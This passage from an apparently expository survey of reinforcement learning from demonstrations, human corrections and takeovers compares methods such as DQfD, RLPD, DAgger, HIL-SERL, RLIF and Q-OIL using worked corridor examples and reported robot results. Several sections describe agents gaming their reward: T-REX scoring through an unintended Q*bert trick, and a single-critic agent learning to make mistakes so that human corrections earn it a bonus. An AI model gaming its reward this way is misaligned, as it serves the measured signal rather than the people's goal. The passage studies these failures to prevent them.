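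But many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal, as Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Maximum entropy methods narrow the choice by also keeping the resulting policy as random as possible. They allow for occasional mistakes, but they still fit a reward that justifies the demonstrations. If the demonstrator always takes a detour, these methods tend to infer a reward for taking it.

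### How small errors grow over a long task

A clone has learned only from states that the demonstrator visited. One mistake can take it to a state that appears in no recording, where its next prediction is more likely to be wrong as well. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, show that the loss can therefore grow with the square of the task's length. Lecture slides from the University of Washington write the bound as

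J(π̂) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

Here J(π̂) and J(π\*) are the total costs of the clone's and the demonstrator's policies, T is the number of steps, and ε is the clone's error rate in the states the demonstrator visits.

Consider a task with T = 100, ε = 0.01 and a loss of 1 for each bad step. If each mistake affected only the step where it happened, the clone would lose Tε, or 1 step, on average. T²ε is 100, so under the bound the clone could lose all 100 steps. The clone has a 37% chance of completing the task without a mistake, and if it never recovers from its first mistake, it loses 37 steps on average. At an error rate of 0.001, still without recovery, it would lose 4.9 steps of a 100-step task but 18.8 steps of a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss.

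This is the worst case. In the corridor, a mistaken step left leads to a cell that the demonstration also covers, and the clone loses only two moves. A cloned driver that drifts towards the edge of the road has more difficulty recovering if the human driver never drifted, because no recording shows how to steer back. An algorithm called DAgger addresses this by asking the demonstrator what to do in the states the clone reaches. Reinforcement learning offers another remedy, since the agent can learn to recover by trial and error.

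### Demonstrations in the agent's memory

Deep Q-learning agents keep their past experience in a replay memory and draw random batches from it to update their action values. A designer can put the demonstrations into this memory, but they contain no information about actions the demonstrator did not take. Suppose the agent's neural network starts with a value of 1.5 for moving left from cell 2. The Q-learning update for cell 1 uses the highest value in cell 2, so its target is 0.9 × 1.5, or 1.35, instead of the correct 0.81. The error then spreads to cell 0.

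The algorithm DQfD, which Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, introduced, prevents this with a margin loss:

J_E = max [ Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a) ] − Q(s,a_E)

The maximum is over all actions a, and a_E is the demonstrator's action. The margin l is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other, so the loss disappears only when the demonstrated action is worth at least 0.8 more than any alternative. If the network values moving right from cell 2 at 0.9, the loss is 1.5 + 0.8 − 0.9 = 1.4, and training pushes the two values apart. The complete loss is

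J = J_DQ + λ₁J_n + λ₂J_E + λ₃J_L2

J_DQ is the ordinary Q-learning loss, J_n is a ten-step version that carries rewards back to earlier states faster, and J_L2 penalises large network weights to limit overfitting.

DQfD trains on the demonstrations alone for 750,000 updates before the agent takes its first action. The agent then adds its own experience to the memory that holds the demonstrations. When the memory is full, DQfD overwrites the agent's oldest experience but never a demonstration. It draws steps with large prediction errors more often, and a bonus makes demonstrated steps more likely to be drawn. With the published settings, a demonstrated step that the network already predicts perfectly is about 16 times as likely to be drawn as one of the agent's own steps that it predicts equally well.

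To provide the demonstrations, a person played each of 42 Atari games three to twelve times. During the first million steps, DQfD outscored a similar agent without demonstrations in 41 games, and that agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. Cloning alone did worse than the demonstrator in every game, but DQfD beat the best demonstration in 14. Some of those 14 wins are weak evidence that demonstrations help, since the agent without them already played much better than this person in games such as Breakout and Pong.

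*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith et al., 2023) omits the imitation loss and the preliminary training. Its algorithm, RLPD (Reinforcement Learning with Prior Data), draws half of every batch from the old data and half from the agent's new experience, which prevents the larger source from crowding out the smaller. Under uniform sampling, 4,000 demonstrated steps stored with 200,000 of the agent's own would make up only about 2% of a batch, and an agent with a million old steps and 10,000 new ones would hardly learn from its own experience.

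RLPD controls inflated values with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Ball and colleagues show that an action value then cannot exceed the size of the final layer's weights:

|Q(s,a)| ≤ ‖w‖

(In this formula, w denotes the network weights, not the weight on advice.) An untried action is therefore unlikely to look far better than the ones in the data, but the agent can still try it. RLPD also uses ten value networks and makes many updates for each step the agent takes.

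RLPD matched or beat the best earlier methods on 21 simulated tasks, including a door-opening task where it beat them by a factor of 2.5. It still beat them on three robotic-hand tasks when Ball and colleagues cut the old data to 22 human demonstrations. With so few demonstrations, it made no progress on any of the three tasks without layer normalisation. Equal sampling mattered most when there was plenty of mediocre data. An agent that started with all of this data in its ordinary memory improved quickly at first but later fell behind.

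### Copying only the better actions

Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, found that the seemingly simpler method of cloning the demonstrator and then improving the clone with reinforcement learning fails in an actor-critic agent. Cloning trains the actor but not the critic, and the untrained critic's misleading estimates ruined the cloned policy almost at once.

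They instead kept an imitation term in the actor's updates throughout training and switched it off wherever the critic preferred the agent's own action:

L = Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖² × 1[ Q(sᵢ,aᵢ) > Q(sᵢ,π(sᵢ)) ]

The first factor is the squared distance between the agent's action and the demonstrator's. The second, called the Q-filter, is 1 if the critic gives the demonstrator's action a higher value than the agent's, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a demonstrator mistakenly stepped left from cell 2. An agent with correct values would value left at 0.729 and right at 0.9, so it would disregard the step. With a poor critic, the filter can discard a good demonstration.

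The main test was a simulated robot arm that had to build a tower of blocks. Nair and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations in virtual reality. The table gives the success rate of each method's best policy.

| Blocks in the tower | Reward for | Demonstrations and reinforcement learning | Cloning | Reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The finished tower | 99% | 65% | 0% |
| 3 | The finished tower | 99% | 1% | 0% |
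| 4 | Each block in place | 91% | 0% | 0% |

The bottom block is already in position, so a two-block tower takes one placement and a three-block tower takes two. If the clone had managed the second placement as often as the first, it would have finished 42% of the three-block towers, but it finished 1%. Compounding errors would produce this kind of drop, although the second placement is also harder in itself.

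Attempts to stack six blocks succeeded only 4% of the time. The rate rose to 32% when some episodes started from the middle of a demonstration, but this requires a simulator that can restore any state. Both figures come from a single training run. The Q-filter sped up learning on three blocks but gave mixed results on taller towers. *SCAPE* (2021), a later paper on robot control, adds that the filter's on-off switching tends to make the updates oscillate.

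### A guide that starts each episode

*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses demonstrations to choose where the agent begins to explore. A guide policy, obtained for instance by cloning, acts for the first h steps of each episode, and the learning agent takes over for the rest. At the start of training, h covers the whole episode. Each time the two together reach a set score, h shrinks, until the agent acts alone.

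A guide helps most when one wrong move undoes all progress. In the long corridor, 40 moves from start to goal, a wandering agent took about 2.2 trillion moves if every mistake sent it back to cell 0. A guide that knows the way can take the agent to the last cell before the goal, leaving it only one correct move to find. Once the agent has learned that move, the guide stops one cell earlier, so the agent again has only one new move to learn. An agent that tosses a coin finds each new move in two episodes on average, so the whole corridor takes about 80 episodes. With a limit of 40 moves per episode, that is at most about 3,200 moves.

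Uchendu and colleagues prove a more general version of this. The experience that a simple ε-greedy agent needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task if it has no guide, but grows only polynomially with a suitable one. The guide has to visit the states a good policy would visit, though it may choose poor actions in them.

They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up any object from a table. With 20 demonstrations, the jump-started agent succeeded in 91% of attempts and cloning in 19%, while an agent with the demonstrations in its replay memory never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations, the agent with the replay memory also reached 92%, so on this task the guide helped mainly when demonstrations were very scarce. On a harder task, picking up one particular object, the jump-started agent had the highest success rate with both 20 and 200 demonstrations.

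Choosing h at random in every episode eventually worked almost as well as shrinking it gradually, so most of the benefit seems to come from the states the guide reaches rather than the order in which the agent practises them. A bad guide could make learning slower than random exploration. Uchendu and colleagues give the example of a guide that stands still in a maze.

### A potential built from demonstrations

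Demonstrations can also be used to shape the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration Through Shaping*, Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) turned them into a shaping potential, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Their method needed significantly fewer demonstrations than HAT, an earlier algorithm for transferring a person's policy to an agent. It also learned much faster and was less affected by imperfect demonstrations.

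*D-Shape* (2022) uses a potential that is easy to write down:

Φ(s) = −d(s,g)

Here g is a state from the demonstration that the agent should try to reach, and d is the distance to it. The agent earns a bonus for moving closer to g. The method needs only one demonstration, which may be imperfect and may omit the demonstrator's actions.

Suppose a poor demonstrator walks to cell 2 of the corridor and stops there. If g is cell 2 and the potential at the goal is zero, the agent earns bonuses of 1.1 and 1 on its way to cell 2. It then receives a penalty of 0.9 for stepping to cell 3, which the bonus for the last step exactly cancels after discounting. The best policy is still to walk to cell 4, but the agent has to take a penalized step before it finds that out.

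In practice the delay can be small. *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) trained a simulated runner with a potential taken from video of a person running. After 12 hours of training, it ran twice as fast as a runner trained without shaping. A potential taken from a weak simulated runner did not slow learning significantly. In *Reward Shaping by Demonstration* (2015), Suay, Brys and colleagues found on three small tasks that shaping through inverse reinforcement learning can withstand bad demonstrations better than shaping with a potential built directly from the demonstrations.

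### From simulators to robots

The scores on Atari games and simulated robot tasks show how much demonstrations helped the algorithms of their time, but not how well current agents play or stack blocks. Most of the methods also needed more experience than a physical robot can easily collect. Nair and colleagues estimated that learning to pick up and place a single block would take about six hours of real time, and they considered learning to stack taller towers impractical outside a simulator.

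RLPD moved to real robots sooner because it learns more from each step. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training physical robots, uses it as the core algorithm. Work on demonstration-based potentials has also continued. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) learns them for real robots from a few demonstrations by searching for both the form of a formula and the numbers in it. The potential is φ(s) + Ψ(m), where m is a memory variable added to the state, and the paper proves that this addition does not change the best policy either. This single method does not show what most robotics laboratories were using in 2025 and 2026.

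### When the demonstrator's habits persist

An agent can reliably surpass its demonstrator only if it has some evidence, apart from the demonstrations, of what would be better. In the combined methods, this evidence is the task reward, and it can make up for very poor demonstrations. In one of Nair and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to slide a puck to a target beyond its reach. Only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded, yet the agent learned the task. It stored every attempt twice, the second time as if the puck's final position had been the target, so a failed demonstration for one target became a successful one for another. (The block-stacking demonstrations were better than they might seem, because the researchers had discarded more than half of the recordings after knocking the tower over.)

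The demonstrator's habits can still persist if the algorithm keeps rewarding imitation. Suppose the demonstrator stepped left from cell 2. Whenever DQfD replays that step, the margin loss pushes the value of moving left towards 0.8 above the value of moving right, even though left is worth less. Nair and colleagues warn that this can make it impossible to improve on the demonstrator. The loss applies only to demonstrated steps, and the Q-learning losses counteract it, so DQfD can sometimes still improve on the demonstrator, as its 14 wins show. But *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combined DQfD with a reward learned from people's comparisons, and its agents often scored significantly below the demonstrator, which Brown and colleagues blame on the margin loss.

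Reducing the weight of imitation over time is only a partial solution. *SCAPE* points out that the right schedule is unclear and that the agent can still copy bad habits meanwhile. RLPD does not train the agent to imitate the demonstrator. It treats demonstrated steps as ordinary experience, so a bad step receives a low value if it leads to a low return. A jump-started agent also learns from its own returns, but it can inherit the guide's biases because the guide determines where it practises.

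### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Without a task reward, cloning and inverse reinforcement learning usually leave the agent no better than the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues overcome this by asking for one more thing, a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. Their algorithm, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), trains a network r̂ to give better demonstrations a higher total reward. For a demonstration j that ranks above a demonstration i, the loss is

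−log [ exp(R̂ⱼ) / (exp(R̂ᵢ) + exp(R̂ⱼ)) ]

where R̂ is the sum of r̂ over the states in a demonstration. T-REX trains on thousands of pairs of short clips from the demonstrations, and an agent then learns from r̂ by ordinary reinforcement learning. It does not need to know which actions the demonstrator took.

Suppose three clumsy demonstrators in the corridor get only as far as cells 1, 2 and 3. A reward equal to the cell number fits their ranking and gives cell 4 the highest reward, although nobody has reached it, which amounts to guessing that the trend continues. This reward can also let an agent accumulate reward indefinitely by moving back and forth between cells 2 and 3.

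In the main experiment, partly trained agents played eight Atari games, and their demonstrations were ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games. In Breakout it averaged 221 points, compared with 32 for the best demonstration, but in Hero it scored nothing, compared with 13,235. In Pong it narrowly beat the best demonstration, but the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner.

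T-REX sometimes scored highly without having inferred the goal. In Q\*bert the agent scored 32,346 points against 800 by repeatedly making an enemy jump off the edge, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. The learned reward predicted the true score poorly in that game.

Brown and colleagues also tested the method with people. Given correctly ranked demonstrations by human novices, T-REX beat the best demonstration in three of five games. In a separate test, workers recruited online compared videos of the partly trained agents. Their majority choice was correct for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games. On simulated walking and running tasks, T-REX did about as well in most cases without human rankings, by assuming that a learning agent's later attempts were better than its earlier ones.

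A ranking cannot reveal a mistake that all the demonstrations share. If every demonstrator takes the same detour, the detour appears in both the better and the worse demonstrations, so T-REX cannot learn from the ranking that it is a mistake.

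## Corrections and taking over control

Someone who records a demonstration cannot know which mistakes the learner will make. A correction is advice that responds to a mistake the learner has made or seems about to make, and it includes a better action. The adviser may name that action or take control and perform it, which is called an intervention or a takeover.

A takeover implies that the agent was doing badly and that the adviser's actions are better, but either can be true without the other. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The driver is right that the car was doing badly, but the car should learn to avoid that situation rather than to brake hard once it is there.

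A proposal can also be much vaguer than a complete action. In COACH (Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans), a method by Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar, the adviser says only whether a continuous action, such as a steering angle, should have been larger or smaller. This method is unrelated to the COACH of MacGlashan and colleagues, which learns from praise.

### Labelling the states the learner visits

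A clone's losses can grow with the square of the task's length because the demonstrations do not cover the states it reaches after a mistake. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), collects the missing labels in rounds:

1. The learner trains on the demonstrations.
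2. It acts in the task, and the program records the states it visits.
3. The demonstrator gives the right action for each of those states.
4. The learner trains again on everything collected so far, and the next round begins at step 2.

The demonstrator may also choose some of the actions in step 2. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) gives the acting policy as pπ\* + (1 − p)π̂, where p is the probability that the demonstrator chooses the action.

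Let ε now be the learner's error rate in the states that it visits itself. Over T steps it makes Tε mistakes on average. If u is the most that one mistake can cost when the demonstrator acts from then on, the total cost has the bound

J(π̂) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε

Cloning has no such bound because its ε is measured only on the demonstrator's states. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, a learner trained by DAgger makes an average of one mistake per attempt. If each mistake wastes two moves, as in the corridor, the learner loses an average of two moves per attempt, or four in a task twice as long.

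This advantage disappears if mistakes are irreversible. A robot that drops a glass at the start may fail the whole task, so u is as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. Another limitation is that the guarantee applies to the best policy in the series, which may not be the last. In the original tests, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game, where a person provided the labels, and at playing Super Mario Bros., where a near-optimal planning program provided them.

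A planning program can label any state, but a person finds this difficult while the learner is driving. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that giving labels without being fully in control can be dangerous and probably makes the labels worse. People tend to steer badly when they don't feel the car respond to the wheel in time.

In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the learner drives until the person decides to take over, and it trains on the person's actions during the takeover. The method also learns a threshold on the learner's uncertainty, which helps predict where the finished policy will perform badly. HG-DAgger drove better than both DAgger and a policy trained by behavioral cloning, in simulation and in a real car. But it copies whatever the person does, so it relies entirely on the person's actions being good.

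### What a takeover does to the update

RLIF (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback) uses the takeover itself as the learning signal instead of imitating the human's corrections. The agent receives a reward of −1 for its last step before a takeover and 0 for every other step, with no task reward. Suppose the agent commits a car to a collision course three steps before that last step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the action that does so has a value of −0.9³, or about −0.73, while an action that avoids the takeover has a value of 0. The agent therefore learns to change course early, even if the driver brakes clumsily after taking over.

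The weakness of RLIF is that it trains the agent only to avoid interventions. If the adviser never interrupts a robot that stands still, standing still earns 0, the same as finishing the task. RLIF therefore needs advisers who take over more often when the agent is doing badly. Luo and colleagues tested it mainly with simulated advisers. Some took over at random, and others took over when the agent's action was clearly worse than their own. On average, RLIF performed two to three times as well as the best variant of DAgger, and its lead grew as the advisers' actions got worse. It also worked on a real robot with a human adviser.

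*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) uses both the complaint and the proposal, again without a task reward. Its method, PVP, gives a high value to the person's action and a low value to the action the agent would have taken in the same state. Temporal-difference updates then spread these values to unlabelled steps. In experiments with people, PVP learned several control tasks, including driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. PVP is designed to imitate the person, so it has no separate evidence for detecting when the person is wrong.

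HIL-SERL, by Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, has that evidence because it keeps the task reward. It treats the person's steps as additional experience for RLPD, the algorithm that draws half of every batch from old data. For an agent that steps left from cell 2 of the corridor, after which the adviser takes over in cell 1 and steps right, the four methods do the following:

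| Method | Agent's step left from cell 2 | Agent's intended action in cell 1 | Adviser's step right from cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Ignored | Ignored | Correct answer to copy |
| RLIF | Reward of −1 | Ignored | Reward of 0 |
| PVP | No label of its own | Low value | High value |
| HIL-SERL | Ordinary experience | Ignored | Ordinary experience, replayed more often |

### Training real robots in an hour or two

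HIL-SERL starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations of a task and a program trained to recognise success from camera images. The robot gets a reward only when this program classifies the task as complete. While the robot practises, an operator can take over at any time with a 3D mouse. A demonstration memory holds the demonstrations and the operator's corrections, and a training memory holds everything that happens during training, including the corrections. HIL-SERL replays steps from both memories equally, so if the demonstration memory contains 5,000 steps and the training memory 20,000, a corrected step is five times as likely to be replayed as one of the robot's own.

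In a 2025 *Science Robotics* paper, Luo and colleagues taught robots to assemble parts of a computer motherboard, a car dashboard and a shelf, to fit a timing belt with two arms, to flip an object in a pan and to whip a block out of a Jenga tower. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours per task, and the robots reached near-perfect success rates on almost all of them. Policies trained to imitate the same amount of human data succeeded about half as often on average and took 1.8 times as long to complete the tasks. The earlier SERL system used demonstrations but no corrections, and Luo and colleagues found that corrections were crucial for the harder tasks.

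Treating all steps as ordinary experience gives credit to the mistakes that lead to a rescue, according to Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. When the operator rescues an attempt, it ends in success, and the value updates carry part of the reward back to the earlier mistakes. With enough experience this error would correct itself, because the updates use the action the robot would take next, not the operator's. But a robot that trains for an hour may not collect enough experience.

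The PACT algorithm uses a model of task progress, trained on the demonstrations, to find the stretch before a takeover when task progress fell. It then checks whether the critic rates the robot's intended action above the operator's. For example, if the ratings are 0.8 and 0.6, PACT subtracts up to 0.2 from the value targets in that stretch, with the largest reduction at the end. If the critic does not rate the robot's action higher, the targets stay the same. PACT also pulls the policy towards the operator's action and away from the rejected one. Over five real tasks, its average success rate was 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL. On the hardest task, it was 62.5%, compared with 10%.

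*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) found that when skilled operators take over from a robot, the actions they take contribute more to its learning than the signal that it was doing badly. The robot has a fixed policy cloned from demonstrations and learns a correction that it adds to each of the clone's actions. Each takeover penalises the steps before it, with smaller penalties for earlier steps (for instance 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025). The difference between the operator's action and the clone's becomes a target for the learned correction. Performance suffered badly without these targets, while the penalties mostly made training faster.

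An agent can also decide state by state how far to trust the proposal. In Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), *OHP-RL*, the policy moves towards the operator's action and away from the rejected one, with a weight that depends on the critic:

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−[Q(s, operator's action) − Q(s, agent's current action)]))

The weight is 0.5 if the critic rates the two actions equally and falls as the agent's own action improves. But with a single reward of 1 for success, the critic's values for the two actions can hardly differ by more than 1, so the target for the weight stays between about 0.27 and 0.73. Even a clearly worse proposal therefore keeps some influence on the policy.

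### When people take over, and how well they then do

All these methods assume something about when people take over and what they do next. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people, all familiar with remote-controlling robots, as they supervised a simulated arm learning three tasks with HIL-SERL. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 steps, around 40,000 of them under human control. The study scored these steps using the state and action values of a reference policy trained for each task.

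People took over when the robot had stopped getting closer to the goal or was moving away from it, rather than in response to single bad actions. The robot's progress over the steps before a takeover, measured by the change in state value, was clearly lower than at other times. Its action just before a takeover was about as good, relative to the best available one, as at other times.

This comparison is somewhat lopsided because one action makes so little difference in fine-grained control. At the study's γ of 0.99, an action that wastes two steps lowers the value by only 2%. A person watching the robot could hardly notice that, so people probably judge a longer stretch. A complaint would then usually refer to several steps, and the fading penalties of Res-HIL are probably closer to what people mean than a penalty on one step.

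The corrections were often poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues divided the number of steps needed to finish after an action by the number needed after the best action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for demonstrations. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from the goal than before.

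The gap between corrections and demonstrations may partly reflect where people took over, because the measure penalizes mistakes more heavily near the goal. In the corridor, a step left scores 1.25 in cell 0 but 3 in cell 3, although it wastes at most two moves in either cell. Taking over is also difficult in itself, because the person has to start from whatever awkward position the robot has reached.

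Some corrections differed from the final policy because the person had another solution in mind. For example, a robot may be learning to grasp an object from the left while the operator keeps grasping it from the right. Both ways may work, but a policy that imitates both can end up with a confused mixture. Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that corrections should guide exploration rather than be copied.

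Correcting robots earlier might make the corrections more useful. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave operators a headset that shows the robot's intended path, so they can step in before an error. People who wait for the error must also demonstrate a recovery, and robots trained on such data sometimes make recovery movements when nothing has gone wrong. Early corrections made these unneeded movements about a tenth as common. The full method also beat HG-DAgger on four real tasks, with an average success rate of 70.3% compared with HG-DAgger's 44.0% for one type of policy. However, it also used a different training objective, so the preview may not account for all of the improvement.

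### A simulated adviser based on progress

Researchers often use simulated advisers to compare algorithms, so a bad model of people can lead them to prefer the wrong algorithm. In tests by Teegavarapu and colleagues, HG-DAgger looked better when the simulated adviser reacted to single bad actions, and HIL-SERL looked better when takeovers came at random. With a perfect adviser, most methods did well and copying was competitive.

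Their own simulated adviser takes over with a probability of about 0.6 if the change in state value over the last nine steps is below a threshold, and with a lower probability otherwise. Once in control, it follows a partly trained policy that succeeds in 50% to 70% of attempts, so its corrections are imperfect too. The threshold that best fitted the human data was −0.158. Because this threshold is negative, the higher probability applies only when the state value has fallen. The rule therefore describes people who react to setbacks more than people who react to a lack of progress.

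Progress was the best of the three predictors of when people intervene, but still a weak one. On held-out data, the rule based on progress predicted 61% of the steps at which people intervened, but only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted were real. These figures were 45% and 11% for an adviser that reacts to single bad actions, and both were 8% for one that acts at random.

The rule did much better at predicting which algorithms would succeed. Four people supervised six algorithms on two simulated tasks in 48 runs, and the progress-based adviser produced the same ranking of the algorithms as the people did. A random ordering would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching. However, HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn in the time allowed, so their relative order means little, and three of the other four algorithms were close variants of one another. The match is encouraging, but a larger group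 of people could easily produce a different order.

### Why one critic would reward mistakes

Q-OIL (Q-Optimistic Intervention Learning) keeps the task reward and adds a small bonus b to every step the person takes. The bonus makes the agent more likely to try what the person did but doesn't force it to. However, ordinary value updates pass the bonus back to earlier steps, including the mistake that made the person take over.

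Suppose an agent with correct values steps left from cell 2 of the corridor. The adviser takes over in cell 1 and steps right, and the bonus b is 0.3. With one critic, the value of moving right from cell 1 rises from 0.81 to 1.11. The next update sets the value of moving left from cell 2 to 0.9 × 1.11, or about 1.00, which is more than the 0.9 for moving right. The agent has learned to make the mistake so that the adviser will correct it. If the adviser always does, the agent can collect the bonus forever, and the value of the mistake climbs to 1.42.

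Q-OIL prevents this with two critics, which learn towards these targets:

Task critic: r + γQ_task(s′,a′)

Optimistic critic: r + b + γQ_task(s′,a′)

The bonus b is 0 unless the person was in control. The policy follows the optimistic critic, but the targets for both critics use the task critic to value the next state, so the bonus never propagates to earlier states. In the example, the optimistic critic's value for moving right from cell 1 still rises to 1.11, while its value for moving left from cell 2 stays at 0.9 × 0.81, or 0.729.

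The bonus in the robot experiments was only 0.025, but with γ at 0.99, a single critic in the corridor would rate the mistake higher for any b above 0.02. Experimental results are consistent with this analysis. Without the separate critics, success fell as the bonus grew, whereas Q-OIL did about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. In a 20-by-20 grid, a single critic overestimated the value of so many cells that the agent got stuck.

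A bad correction also receives the bonus at first. If the adviser wrongly steps left from cell 1, the optimistic critic assigns that step a value of 0.656 + 0.3 = 0.956, compared with 0.81 for moving right. As the agent repeats the step without the bonus, the average falls, and moving right has the higher value once about half of the recorded steps are the agent's own. Q-OIL also imitates the person's actions slightly, with a weight of 0.1 that does not shrink, so bad corrections can continue to have some influence.

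With the four human advisers, Q-OIL learned faster than the other methods and needed fewer interventions. It then trained a real robot arm to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Success rates on these tasks were 10% to 50% higher than with the other methods, and human effort was almost 30% lower, but one person supervised all of these runs.

In two further tasks, learning started from a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Q-OIL put a bottle into a bag's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while a method that combined imitation and reinforcement learning never succeeded. On a pouring task, Q-OIL succeeded in seven of ten attempts and the other method in three of ten, a difference that could be due to chance.

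### Corrections for large robot models

Companies now use takeovers to improve such models after their initial training. *π\*0.6* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) describes RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". The model first learns from demonstrations of many tasks, then practises while people correct it. A value function estimates the advantage of each action, and the program uses this estimate to label the action good or bad. The model learns to produce actions given the label, so the operator can ask for "good" ones at run time. This way, the model can learn from poor actions without copying them.

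This scheme gives corrections special status. *ROVE* (2026), a humanoid robotics paper from XPENG Robotics and several universities, says that RECAP assumes corrections are good. It says the same of HIL-SERL, but that seems too strong, because HIL-SERL can learn from the task reward that a correction was poor.

The assumption is especially doubtful for humanoids. To take over, an operator in a virtual-reality headset has to match the robot's posture and hand position, then continue from a state close to failure with little sense of touch. Even skilled operators hesitate or pull the hand back before they make progress. *ROVE* calls this the adaptation phase and places a penalty of 500 at its end, so that neither the robot's failure nor the operator's fumbling counts as part of a good recovery. Every other step has a penalty of 1, and success ends the attempt with no penalty.

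The value function in *ROVE* also favours better outcomes. Suppose two recoveries from the same position had returns of −40 and −200. Ordinary regression would value the position at their average, −120. *ROVE* gives more weight to outcomes above the current estimate, so with weights of 0.9 above and 0.1 below, the value is −56. Actions from the slower recovery, which returned −200, then look worse than the position's estimated value, and the model learns to avoid them. If the better recovery was partly luck, −56 is too optimistic.

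Over three rounds of practice and correction, the robot's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster. With HG-DAgger, the robot did worse on both tasks than before any corrections, and its movements became hesitant. This would be expected, since HG-DAgger copies the adaptation phase along with the recovery.

### Automating the takeover

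If people mostly step in because the robot is making little progress, a program might do the same. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that tracks V, the estimated value of the robot's position. It calculates risk by adding up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate and multiplying the sum by the distance still to go, 1 − V. Suppose V is expected to rise by 0.02 per step but has been stuck at 0.4 for ten steps. If older steps count as much as recent ones, the shortfall is 0.2 and the risk is 0.12. The same stall at a value of 0.9 gives a risk of only 0.02, so the program waits longer before stepping in near the end.

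When the risk is high enough, the program searches a memory of earlier takeovers for a similar situation, picks a promising state that the robot reached afterwards, and steers the robot towards it. On five real tasks, people controlled the robot for 14.6% of steps, compared with 34.3% under plain HIL-SERL, which is the reported 57% reduction in human interventions. These figures cover only the new training runs, not the earlier ones that supplied the memory. The average success rate rose from 81% to 88%, a small difference for 100 test attempts per method.

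The same group followed up with *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) and found that the original program did not improve average success. The new version learns during training when to help and which kind of help to give. It can steer the robot back to a demonstrated path or run a program of movements written for the task, and it regularly leaves the robot alone to see how well it performs without help. The table gives the averages from each group's own five tasks.

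| Experiment | Method | Success rate | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | HIL-SERL | 58.0% | 47.1% |
| | PACT | 82.5% | 32.3% |
| Deng and colleagues | HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| | UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| | UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| | UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

HIL-SERL's success rates here are well below the near-perfect ones its developers reported. The tasks, robots and training times differ, and each group had more reason to perfect its own method than its rival's. Percentages of human control are also hard to compare between papers, because they depend on the operator. In a whiteboard-wiping task, people using HIL-SERL controlled the robot for 30.5% of steps in one experiment and 63.1% in the other, although both experiments used the same model of robot arm and were run by researchers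 from the same group.

They also leave out the attention a human supervisor has to give. In UniIntervene++, a person can still take over to prevent damage, so somebody has to watch the robot even if they touch the controls in fewer than 1% of steps. Deng and colleagues likewise expect people to remain necessary for rare or dangerous failures. Their program may step in too early or too late if its value estimates are wrong, and its memory is least useful for failures it has not seen before.

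## Comparing two behaviours and learning a reward from the answers

The adviser watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and says which is better. This takes less effort and skill than taking over from a robot, which requires the adviser to watch it constantly and be able to do the task. An algorithm can use many of these answers to build a reward model, a function that predicts how good a behaviour is. The agent then learns from these predictions instead of a programmed reward.

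Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach tasks that people can recognise but not perform, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a body unlike ours. They also found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. A person comparing two clips can judge one against the other, without having to remember what earned a 6 out of 10 an hour earlier.

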